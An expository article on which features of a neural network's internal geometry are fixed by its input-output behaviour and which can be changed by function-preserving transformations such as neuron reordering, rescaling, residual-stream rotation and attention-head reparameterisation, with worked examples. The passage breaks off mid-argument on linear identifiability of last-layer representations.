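# Which parts of a neural network's internal geometry its behaviour fixes, and which can be changed freely

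## How two networks can agree in every output and differ inside

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. It works in stages, producing intermediate lists of numbers along the way. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology study these intermediate numbers to find out how a network (or a brain) arrives at its answers. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that this practice assumes the way these numbers arrange the inputs reflects the computation. The assumption is only partly true, because two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still arrange the inputs differently inside. Some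 features of the arrangement therefore follow from the network's behaviour, while others depend on how somebody happened to build or train it.

### Layers, activations and outputs

Each stage of a network is called a layer. A typical layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Each entry of the layer's output belongs to one neuron, and its value for a given input is that neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication and bias addition. Training adjusts the weights and biases in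 small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = A · ReLU(Wx + b)

where W holds the weights of the first layer, b its biases, and A the readout weights, which turn the hidden activations into the output.

In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the final layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Language models work the same way, with one logit for each word or word fragment that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it rather than replacing it. People who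 study the hidden layers of a language model usually look at the residual stream at some depth.

### Representations and their geometry

A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. "Representation" can also mean the set of these vectors over many inputs. A layer with 1,000 neurons maps each input to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The layer's geometry consists of the distances and angles between these points, the number of dimensions they spread over, and the shapes they form.

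Nobody can look at 1,000 dimensions directly, so researchers commonly summarise them with a representational similarity matrix (RSM), a table of the similarities between the representations of every pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues measure similarity by the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If H is a matrix with one column of activations per input, the RSM is HᵀH. Dividing an inner product by the lengths of the two vectors gives their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two networks can be compared by computing both RSMs on the same inputs and correlating their entries. Renumbering the neurons, or rotating all the representations together, changes no inner product, so two networks whose RSMs differ must differ in more than the labelling of their neurons.

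A linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations is enough to read some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher records the activations for many inputs with and without the property, then trains a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the property can be read from that layer in this way.

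### A worked example with two inputs

A simple example is a network with two input numbers, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It has no biases and no ReLU, to keep the arithmetic simple. Its first layer and its readout are both the identity matrix, which copies its input. The input (1,0) therefore produces the hidden vector (1,0) and the output (1,0), and the input (0,1) produces the hidden vector (0,1) and the output (0,1). The two hidden vectors are at right angles.

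We now multiply the first layer by the matrix Q = [[1,1],[0,1]], which replaces the first number of a vector with the sum of both numbers and keeps the second. The hidden vector for (1,0) is still (1,0), but the one for (0,1) becomes (1,1). This alone would change the output, so we also multiply the readout by the inverse of Q, [[1,−1],[0,1]], which subtracts the second number from the first. The inverse leaves (1,0) unchanged and sends (1,1) back to (0,1).

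| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector for input (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Hidden vector for input (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| Inner product of the two | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine of the two | 0 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Distance between them | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| Outputs | (1,0) and (0,1) | (1,0) and (0,1) |

The two networks give the same output for every input, not only the two in the table, because the readout undoes Q for any hidden vector. But an analyst who compared only the hidden layers would report that the first network treats the two inputs in the table as unrelated and the second treats them as rather similar.

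*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) states the general rule that, in two-layer networks without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix can take the place of Q, provided the readout is multiplied by its inverse. Changing the upper right 1 in Q to 10 raises the cosine to 0.995, while changing it to −10 gives −0.995, which makes the two inputs appear to be near-opposites. But the two hidden vectors can never coincide, because the readout would then have to give both inputs the same output. In this network they also can't lie on one line through the origin, because their outputs don't.

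With ReLU back in the hidden layer, the trick no longer works for every input. If an input has no negative numbers, Q produces none for ReLU to set to zero, so the two networks still give the same output. For the input (−1,1), the original network produces (0,1) at the hidden layer and outputs (0,1). In the altered network, Q produces (0,1), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the inverse of Q turns it back into (−1,1). The two networks therefore compute different functions, even though they still agree on both inputs in the table.

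### Four strengths of "unchanged behaviour"

Two networks can "behave the same" in four senses that matter for the relation between behaviour and geometry. They may compute the same function on all inputs, give the same outputs on some set of data, predict the same labels on that data, or merely reach the same accuracy on it. Each sense guarantees the ones after it but not the ones before it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, similarly notes that definitions of a harmless change to a network's weights vary both in what has to stay the same and in the range of inputs over which it has to.

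The strictest standard is that two networks compute the same function on all inputs. Testing can't establish this when there are too many inputs to try, so results that meet this standard usually rely on algebra, as the first version of the example did. Theiss and colleagues use this standard throughout, with ReLU networks that have one hidden layer. They give pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated RSMs. These pairs depend on having more hidden neurons than the function needs, because a neuron with a readout weight of zero contributes nothing to the output but still adds to the inner products. They also show that networks can compute different functions and have highly correlated RSMs. The networks are very small, chosen because every step can be proved. The results therefore show what is possible but not how often it happens in practice.

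Agreement on the data says nothing about inputs outside it. A classic toy problem, exclusive-or (XOR), asks for the output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two ReLU networks that solve it, each with two hidden neurons:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both networks give the right answer on all four inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) one outputs 0 and the other 1. Their hidden layers differ even on the four inputs. The difference network maps (0,0) and (1,1) to the same hidden point and keeps (1,0) and (0,1) apart, while the sum network merges (1,0) with (0,1) and separates the other two. When Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights, they also found that the solutions fell into two families with different functions, and that RSMs from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated.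 In networks without a nonlinearity, this grade leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could pick a solution whose hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a single pixel and outputs its colour, so running it over every pixel produces a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from each generation. The second had the same layered architecture but started with random weights, and was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, to match the first network's colours pixel by pixel. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its activations can be drawn as an image too. In the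 bred network, these images show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they are a disorderly patchwork with no such symmetry until the output layer.

The difference matters when the weights are changed. Varying a single weight in the bred network can open or close the skull's mouth, whereas varying one in the copy produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the copy has an order that is hidden when neurons are examined one at a time and would appear if the axes were rotated. They report that the disorder persists when they use other axes and when they vary the weights in random directions. The evidence is limited to a few images drawn by toy networks, and the contrast between the hidden layers is largely a visual judgement. But it shows that two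 networks with matching outputs can differ inside even when nobody has used algebra to build in the difference.

Two networks give an input the same label whenever the same logit is largest in both, even if the logits' values differ. Logits of 2 and 1 for "cat" and "dog" give "cat" a probability of 73%, while logits of 9 and 1 give it more than 99.9%, but the label is "cat" in both cases. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier five times and found test images for which every run chose the true label, but with markedly different probabilities. A change that preserves labels may therefore alter the outputs considerably, and when it does, changes in the hidden layers are less surprising.

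Equal accuracy is by far the weakest of the four. Suppose two models each label 97% of 1,000 test inputs correctly, so that each gets 30 wrong. Wherever they disagree, at least one must be wrong. They disagree on 60 inputs, or 6%, if their errors fall on different inputs, and on none if they make the same 30 mistakes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) both give the general upper bound on disagreement, which is the sum of the two error rates.

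Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was about 91.7% each time, yet pairs of runs disagreed on about 8% of the test images, roughly half the maximum possible at that accuracy. Starting every run from the same weights and feeding in the data in the same order removed all disagreement on one type of processor. On graphics chips, whose arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable, runs still disagreed on 3.7% of the images. Accuracy hardly changed in any of these conditions. The networks are small and old by present standards, but the lesson doesn't depend on their size. When a paper reports that an intervention changed a network's geometry but "left performance unchanged", the network may still answer differently on a noticeable share of inputs.

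Even perfect agreement in labels or outputs has been shown only for the inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree because the test inputs are easy, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### What the gap leaves open

We first need to establish which features of the geometry behaviour fixes, and under which grade of "same behaviour". The worked example showed that inputs that need different outputs also need different hidden vectors. Klabunde and colleagues note that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference, but we can't infer from matching outputs whether the representations match.

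Somebody could also use this freedom by trying to train the network towards an arrangement of the inputs that they prefer, perhaps because it is easier to read, while holding the outputs steady. Which arrangements can training impose in this way, and how much does imposing them change the network's behaviour?

The remaining question is how to interpret the internals of a single trained network. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) argues that any tool built on distances between hidden activations is sensitive to choices in the weights that don't affect what the network computes. Theiss and colleagues, however, prove that under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights singles out one geometry, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Whether a trained network's geometry can be interpreted this way therefore depends largely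 on whether ordinary training makes a similar choice, which we cannot determine from the function alone.

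## Transformations that change hidden layers and leave every output the same

In the two-input example, a matrix changed a hidden layer and an adjusted readout undid the change. Most known function-preserving transformations (changes to the weights that alter hidden layers but no output on any input) work the same way. They differ mainly in what lies between the change and its reversal. The next layer can undo almost any change if only linear steps lie between, but few changes can still be undone after passing through a nonlinear function. With exact arithmetic, the transformations below preserve the whole function, which is the strictest of the four grades, though most experiments on them measure only accuracy.

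### Which changes pass through an activation function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turned this idea into a definition. Let σ be the layer's nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which is also called its activation function. We may multiply a layer's values by an invertible matrix A just before σ if there is another invertible matrix B such that

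σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z.

For some invertible matrices A, there is an invertible matrix B such that applying A before the activation function has the same effect as applying B after it. The next layer can then cancel B by multiplying its weights by B⁻¹. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of the activation function. In a deep network, each hidden layer can have its own A. The weights Wᵢ of layer i become AᵢWᵢBᵢ₋₁⁻¹ and its biases bᵢ become Aᵢbᵢ, so each layer cancels the previous layer's change and then applies its own, except the last layer, which only cancels the previous change.

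For ReLU, the allowed matrices are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. The matrix Q from the two-input example shows why these matrices cannot mix neurons. Q replaces z₁ with z₁ + z₂, so B would have to produce ReLU(z₁ + z₂) as a weighted sum p·ReLU(z₁) + q·ReLU(z₂). The values (1, 0) require p = 1, but the values (1, −1) require p = 0 because z₁ + z₂ is then zero.

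The allowed transformations depend on the activation function. A network with no activation function, the case Braun and colleagues study, allows any invertible matrix. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, allows the same transformations as ReLU. The sigmoid, eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), allows only reordering the neurons. A power such as z³ allows reordering them and multiplying each by any nonzero number, positive or negative.

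Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU case on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied one layer's weights by either a random matrix from the group or a random rotation, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). The network lost much less accuracy with matrices from the group than with rotations. This is expected, because no later weights can exactly undo a typical rotation once ReLU has been applied.

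They also measured how much of the difference between independently trained networks these changes can explain. They fed the early layers of one network into the late layers of another through a small connecting layer, the only part they trained. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale its inputs, the combined network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. With an unrestricted linear map and an added constant, it lost almost no accuracy. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much of the difference, but the networks also mix features in ways that no ReLU symmetry can reproduce. However, because the connecting layer is trained for accuracy, the test shows only that the late layers can use the early ones, not that the two networks compute the same function.

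### Reordering, rescaling and flipping neurons

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron contributes a·σ(w·x + b) to the output, where w is its incoming weights, b its bias and a its outgoing weights. The table lists five changes to these neurons. Rank here means the number of dimensions the hidden vectors span.

| Change | What happens to (w, b, a) | Activation function | Lengths and angles | Rank | Individual neurons |
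|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | Neurons swap places, with all their weights | Any | Same | Same | Numbering changes |
| Rescale by c > 0 | (cw, cb, a/c) | ReLU | Usually change | Same | Activations grow or shrink |
| Flip the sign | (−w, −b, −a) | tanh | Same | Same | High and low swap |
| Duplicate | (w, b, a₁) and (w, b, a₂), with a₁ + a₂ = a | Any | Usually change | Same | Two neurons share one role |
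| Add a silent neuron | New neuron (w, b, 0) | Any | Usually change | Same or one higher | New neuron has no role in the output |

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the output the same because the output is a sum over neurons, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. Reordering also leaves the representational similarity matrix (RSM) the same, but the seventh neuron in one network need not correspond to the seventh in another.

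Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. A neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes 3·ReLU(2x). Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives 0.3·ReLU(20x). For x = 1, the activation rises from 2 to 20 but the output is still 6, and for x = −1 both versions give 0. A negative c would fail because it would make positive values negative, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

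Rescaling neurons by different factors can change the angles between hidden vectors. Suppose two inputs have hidden vectors (1,1) and (1,0), with a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 gives (10,1) and (10,0), with a cosine of 0.995. Multiplying the second neuron's instead gives (1,10) and (1,0), with a cosine of 0.10. The two inputs can therefore look almost identical or almost unrelated, depending on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the output. Positive rescaling does preserve right angles, however. ReLU activations are never negative, so the inner product of two hidden vectors is zero only when no neuron is active for both inputs, and positive rescaling can't switch a neuron on or off.

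Some changes need no compensation in the next layer. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number doesn't change the normalised result. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* also lists a shift before softmax. If we add the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class, all the logits for an input move by the same amount and the probabilities don't change. This preserves the function only if we count the probabilities, rather than the logits, as the output.

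The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves its contribution the same. All lengths and angles stay the same too, but a neuron that was strongly positive for pictures of dogs is now strongly negative for them. The survey reports that, under known conditions, tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only by reordering and sign flips (the next section discusses how far outputs determine weights). Reordering and sign flips don't change inner products, so under those conditions the function fixes the RSM completely.

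### Flips that need help from elsewhere

The intertwiner group covers only linear maps from a layer to itself, so it leaves out some changes that preserve every output. One such change uses the sigmoid identity s(−z) = 1 − s(z). We can flip the signs of a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then add each old outgoing weight to the bias of the unit it feeds. The neuron's activation changes from h to 1 − h, which can change the angles between hidden vectors but not the distances between them.

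ReLU satisfies the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so reversing the sign of a neuron's incoming weights subtracts z from its output. Consider three neurons with no biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1). Because the incoming weights sum to zero, the three z values also sum to zero on every input, and reversing all three neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. Before the reversal, the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) have the hidden vectors (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), which are at right angles. Afterwards, both inputs have the hidden vector (0,0,1), although the network is the same size. This is possible only because the network gives both inputs the same output, 1.

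Such a reversal normally works only when the weights happen to cancel, but spare neurons can supply the missing linear term when they don't. Theiss and colleagues include these combinations in their classification of one-hidden-layer networks. They note that even the smallest networks that compute a given function can differ in ways that reordering, rescaling and sign flips don't explain.

### Duplicated and added neurons

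A duplicate neuron has the same incoming weights and bias as the original, and the outgoing weights of the two copies add up to the original outgoing weight. These two weights need not be equal or even have the same sign, since 3·ReLU(2x) is the same function as 5·ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x). The neuron's activations now count twice in every inner product, which has the same effect on the RSM as multiplying one neuron's activations by √2. Duplication can therefore increase a feature's share of the geometry even under activation functions that don't allow rescaling, but only in whole-number steps.

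The simplest addition is a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, which can raise the rank because its activations need not be a linear combination of the existing neurons' activations. A less obvious addition is a group of identical neurons whose outgoing weights add up to zero, such as two with weights of 5 and −5. Someone looking for unused neurons by deleting them one at a time would miss this pair, because deleting either one alone changes the output.

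Theiss and colleagues proved that all the changes in their classification, including the combined flips, affect the hidden layer through three basic operations and their inverses: adding, duplicating and scaling features, where a feature is one neuron's activations over the inputs. Their argument uses the fact that an RSM is a sum over neurons. If vⱼ is the list of neuron j's activations on all the inputs, then

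HᵀH = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + vₙvₙᵀ.

The sum splits into an essential part, from features that the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features that cancel out or have no outgoing weight. In a ReLU network, rescaling can give each term any positive weight. An essential feature can't disappear, so every version of the network must have at least one neuron that switches on or off at that feature's boundary in input space. The side on which the neuron is active can change, as it did for the three neurons above.

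This has serious consequences for comparing networks with brains, which researchers often do by correlating a network's RSM with one from brain recordings of responses to the same inputs. Theiss and colleagues show that, for a fixed function, the range of possible correlations widens as the network gets wider, until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If the inputs are few enough relative to their dimension, as is typical for a set of large images, the correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. Reaching these limits takes at most P(P−1)/2 − 1 extra neurons for P inputs, which is 44 for ten inputs and 4,949 for a hundred. Like their smaller examples, this result shows only what is possible, not what training produces.

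### Rotating the residual stream

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduce the set of allowed transformations. Godfrey and colleagues point out that layers joined by skip connections must share the same matrix A, because otherwise the network would add vectors written in different coordinates. In a transformer every layer adds to the residual stream, so any transformation of the stream must be the same at all depths. However, the stream allows more transformations than a ReLU layer does, because no activation function acts on its coordinates one by one. The only nonlinear step between the stream and a layer that takes it as input is normalisation.

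A common form is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a transformer with RMSNorm allows any orthogonal change of the stream, that is, any rotation or reflection, provided the learned scales are first moved into the weights that follow. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so its transpose undoes it. If we write stream vectors as rows, the changes are:

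- The embedding matrix, which supplies each word's starting vector, becomes W_embd·Q.
- Each matrix that writes to the stream becomes W_out·Q, and its bias b_out becomes b_out·Q.
- Each matrix that reads from the stream becomes Qᵀ·W_in.
- The final matrix, which produces the logits, becomes Qᵀ·W_head.

The stream then starts as xQ instead of x. Since a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, dividing by the length gives the original result multiplied by Q. The reading matrix removes the Q, so the layer receives what it received in the original network. The layer writes its usual result multiplied by Q, which adds correctly to the rotated stream. The same happens in every layer, and the final matrix then removes Q.

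The learned scales have to move into the next weight matrix because they stretch particular axes, so scaling doesn't commute with rotation. Suppose the stream vector is (3, 4) and the scales are 2 and 1. RMSNorm divides by the length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8), and scaling gives (1.2, 0.8). If we first rotate (3, 4) by a quarter turn to (−4, 3), normalising and scaling give (−1.6, 0.6), and rotating back gives (0.6, 1.6) instead of (1.2, 0.8). Once the scales are part of the next weight matrix, RMSNorm only divides by the length, which rotation doesn't change, so rotating before it and back afterwards gives the original result.

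Like any rotation, this one preserves lengths, angles, rank and the RSM, but it can replace each coordinate with a mixture of thousands of others. The function therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes in the stream. Training can still make some axes stand out, for reasons covered in a later section.

The absolute length of a residual stream vector is also arbitrary in these models. Multiplying the embeddings and everything the layers write to the stream by the same positive number changes nothing after normalisation, except through a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

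Many older transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before dividing by their standard deviation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation of the residual stream no longer cancels out. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, which converts the model to RMSNorm without changing its outputs.

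This conversion works because, in the usual design, every layer applies LayerNorm to the stream before using it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so nothing downstream depends on that mean. We can therefore also add the same constant to every coordinate of every embedding without changing any output. In two dimensions, adding 10 to each coordinate of (1,−1) and (−1,1) gives (11,9) and (9,11), which raises their cosine from −1 to 0.98 but leaves the distance between them the same. Cosines taken directly from the stream of a LayerNorm model are therefore easy to misread.

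### Inside an attention head

Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the normalised stream vector at each position by the matrices W_q, W_k and W_v to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The inner product of one position's query and another's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output projection W_o, and adds the result to the stream.

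Each head allows two kinds of matrix change. For any invertible matrices M and N of the right size,

- W_q becomes W_q·M and W_k becomes W_k·(M⁻¹)ᵀ;
- W_v becomes W_v·N and W_o becomes N⁻¹·W_o.

The score contains the product W_q·W_kᵀ, in which M and M⁻¹ cancel. Softmax acts only on the scores, so the attention weights don't change either. The weighted average of the values is linear, so N passes through it and cancels with N⁻¹. Reordering the heads also preserves the function, because the layer adds up their contributions.

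These changes are much freer than rotations. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we divide the first coordinate of every key by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10, all the scores stay the same, but the keys become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98. We therefore learn little about the function just by comparing keys with keys, or values with values. The scores and the vectors that a head adds to the stream, however, stay the same under these changes.

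In a typical attention layer of this kind, no other changes leave every output the same. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that if two attention layers compute the same function, they have equally many heads and differ only by head reordering and the matrices M and N. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads share the same product W_q·W_kᵀ. Almost all weight settings satisfy these conditions. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) likewise describes this set of changes as maximal outside a small exceptional set. An exception occurs when two heads have identical scores. Only the sum of their W_v·W_o products then matters, so part of one head's product can be moved to the other without changing the output, as with duplicated neurons.

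Design choices that engineers made for other reasons reduce this freedom. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) argues that splitting attention into heads is one of them. A single head of 4,096 dimensions would have about 16.8 million free numbers in M, while 32 heads of 128 dimensions have about 524,000 in total.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, has a larger effect. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the position in the text, so that scores depend on how far apart two positions are. This puts a rotation matrix between W_q and W_kᵀ, and M cancels only if it commutes with that rotation at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those above, the only matrices that commute with it rotate and rescale each pair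 separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in M from 16,384 to 128. The matrices N are unaffected because RoPE doesn't change the values.

Some models also normalise each query and key to a fixed length before taking the inner product. This query-key normalisation prevents M from changing lengths, for the same reason that RMSNorm allows only rotations of the stream. If the normalisation has no learned scales, or equal ones, M can be any rotation, unless RoPE follows, in which case M can only rotate each pair of coordinates. Unequal learned scales restrict M further. W_q and W_k can each still be multiplied by any positive number, because the normalisation removes it.

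In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of key and value weights. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all the heads in a group must therefore share the same rotation of the values.

Tran and colleagues tested whether these symmetries explain the differences between trained models. They took small six-layer transformers, restarted the first attention layer from different random weights, and retrained only that layer. Mixing the weights of two such models normally gives a worse model than either. Aligning the heads and finding suitable matrices M and N cut this loss in performance to 7 to 12% of its original size, while reordering the heads alone usually left more than half of it. However, when they retrained whole models on large datasets, no alignment they tried removed the loss. They caution that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries that span several layers of a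 deep model, so the failure could come from missing symmetries or from real differences in function.

Transformers also contain ordinary layers of neurons between the attention layers, and the activation function restricts which changes are possible there, as usual. In the common gated design, one matrix produces values that go through the activation function, and a second matrix produces values that multiply the results. You can multiply a neuron's weights in the second matrix by any nonzero number without changing the output, as long as you divide its outgoing weights by the same number. You can also reorder the neurons, but a general rotation would change the output.

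### Rotation in large language models

Engineers now routinely use these transformations to shrink large models. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its coordinates line up with the directions in which it varies most, then delete the least important coordinates. Different depths call for different rotations, so a single Q for the whole network is not enough. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), which chooses rotations that make the weights easier to compress, explains that the skip connections then need extra matrices to convert between coordinates. With these matrices added, the compressed models no longer have exactly the original architecture.

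Rotation also helps with quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so if one coordinate is 100 times larger than the rest, a scale wide enough to include it rounds the others to zero. Language models have such outliers. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) spreads them out by rotating the stream with randomised Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size but different signs. A four-dimensional one can turn (8,0,0,0) into (4,4,4,4), which has the same length and no outlier.

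The method uses most of the symmetries described above and shows their limits. It builds the rotations of the residual stream, and of the values within each head, into the weights. RoPE prevents this for queries and keys, so the model has to rotate both after the position step each time it runs. The model also has to rotate the activations of the neurons between attention layers on each run. *GaugeQuant* reports that the small pairwise rotations RoPE still permits are too few to be useful against outliers.

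In exact arithmetic, rotating the hidden layers leaves the outputs unchanged. Computers round, so QuaRot's guarantee holds "assuming sufficient precision". The published results measure rotation and compression together. With everything in four bits, QuaRot raised Llama-2 70B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by at most 0.47. The model kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy on tasks given without examples. QuaRot describes Llama-2 models with six or eight bits as lossless, even with simple rounding. After deleting up to a quarter of the parameters, SliceGPT kept 99% of zero-shot accuracy for Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B, and 90% for the smaller Phi-2.

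These figures measure average performance, so they can't show that the models gave the same answer to each input. But rotation itself is very unlikely to do noticeable damage, because any harm would have appeared in the eight-bit results along with the rounding errors. The claim that the outputs are identical rests on the proof, and the experiments show that it holds well enough in models with tens of billions of parameters.

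Models that differ only in their choice of rotation compute the same function at full precision, but they differ in quality after their numbers are rounded, because rounding treats each coordinate separately. *DFRot* (2024) describes how SpinQuant and OSTQuant, two successors to QuaRot, train the rotation instead of drawing it at random, and reports significant improvements across a range of datasets.

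## What a network's outputs reveal about its hidden layers

The transformations in the previous section show how much a hidden layer can change without affecting the outputs. To find out what can't change, we have to work backwards from the outputs to the layer. How much we can infer depends on how much computation lies between them. We can infer little from behaviour about most early layers, but a language model's output probabilities usually determine its last hidden layer up to a single unknown matrix.

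### The minimum that every layer must keep

As the two-input example showed, inputs with different outputs need different hidden vectors. The same holds in a deeper network at every layer through which all the information passes. In a transformer, the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" have the same vector in the residual stream at the last word before the first layer, because the last word is the same. Their outputs can still differ because attention later brings in information from the other words. The argument therefore applies to the residual stream at all positions together, and to the last position alone only after the final attention layer.

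The later layers must also be able to use the difference. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure this relative to a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is how much the predictors' lowest achievable error falls when they are given the representation. In the XOR problem, with four equally likely inputs, guessing the answer has an error of one bit. A linear classifier given the raw inputs can't lower this error, so the inputs contain no linearly usable information about the answer, although all four are different points. Given the hidden layer of either XOR network from the first section, a linear classifier can bring the error as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is one bit.

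Those two hidden layers arrange the inputs quite differently, but the remaining layers can produce the required outputs from either arrangement. If the remaining layers could compute any function, they could do this from every arrangement that kept apart the inputs that need different outputs.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two representations with the same information about the input have the same information about every answer that can be computed from it. The reverse isn't true, because each network may discard different irrelevant details. One road-sign classifier might lose the colour of the sky, and another the position of the sign. Almudévar and Ortega also show that two representations with the same information about a detailed answer have the same information about any coarser version of it. For example, if they match on an animal's species, they match on whether it is a bird.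 A network with more detailed outputs therefore has to keep more information in its layers. A language model has to keep a great deal, because it gives a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments).

### Why the last hidden layer has the least freedom

A network computes its logits from its last hidden layer in a single linear step. Let f(x) be the last hidden vector for input x, M its number of dimensions, and g(y) the vector of weights for label y. The logit for label y is f(x)·g(y). (A bias counts as an extra dimension whose activation is always 1.) A table of logits, with one row per input and one column per label, is the product of a table of hidden vectors and a table of weights, so its rank can't exceed M. A network whose logits have rank 50 must have at least 50 dimensions in its last hidden layer, whatever its architecture.

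Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the probabilities determine only the differences between logits. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions of its last layer that affect these differences. It proves that any two models with the same next-token probabilities have the same effective complexity, even if their last layers differ in width.

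Two dimensions are enough to preserve the predicted labels alone, however many labels there are. We can space the weight vectors evenly around a circle and point each hidden vector towards the weight vector of its predicted label. That label's logit is then always the largest, even with 50,000 labels. We can also put the labels around the circle in any order, so we can't infer from the predictions which labels are neighbours.

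### Deriving the last layer from the probabilities

The probabilities reveal more than the number of dimensions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. This includes ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and BERT. Suppose a second model, with hidden vectors f′(x) of the same dimension and label weights g′(y), gives the same probabilities for every input and label. The proof has four steps:

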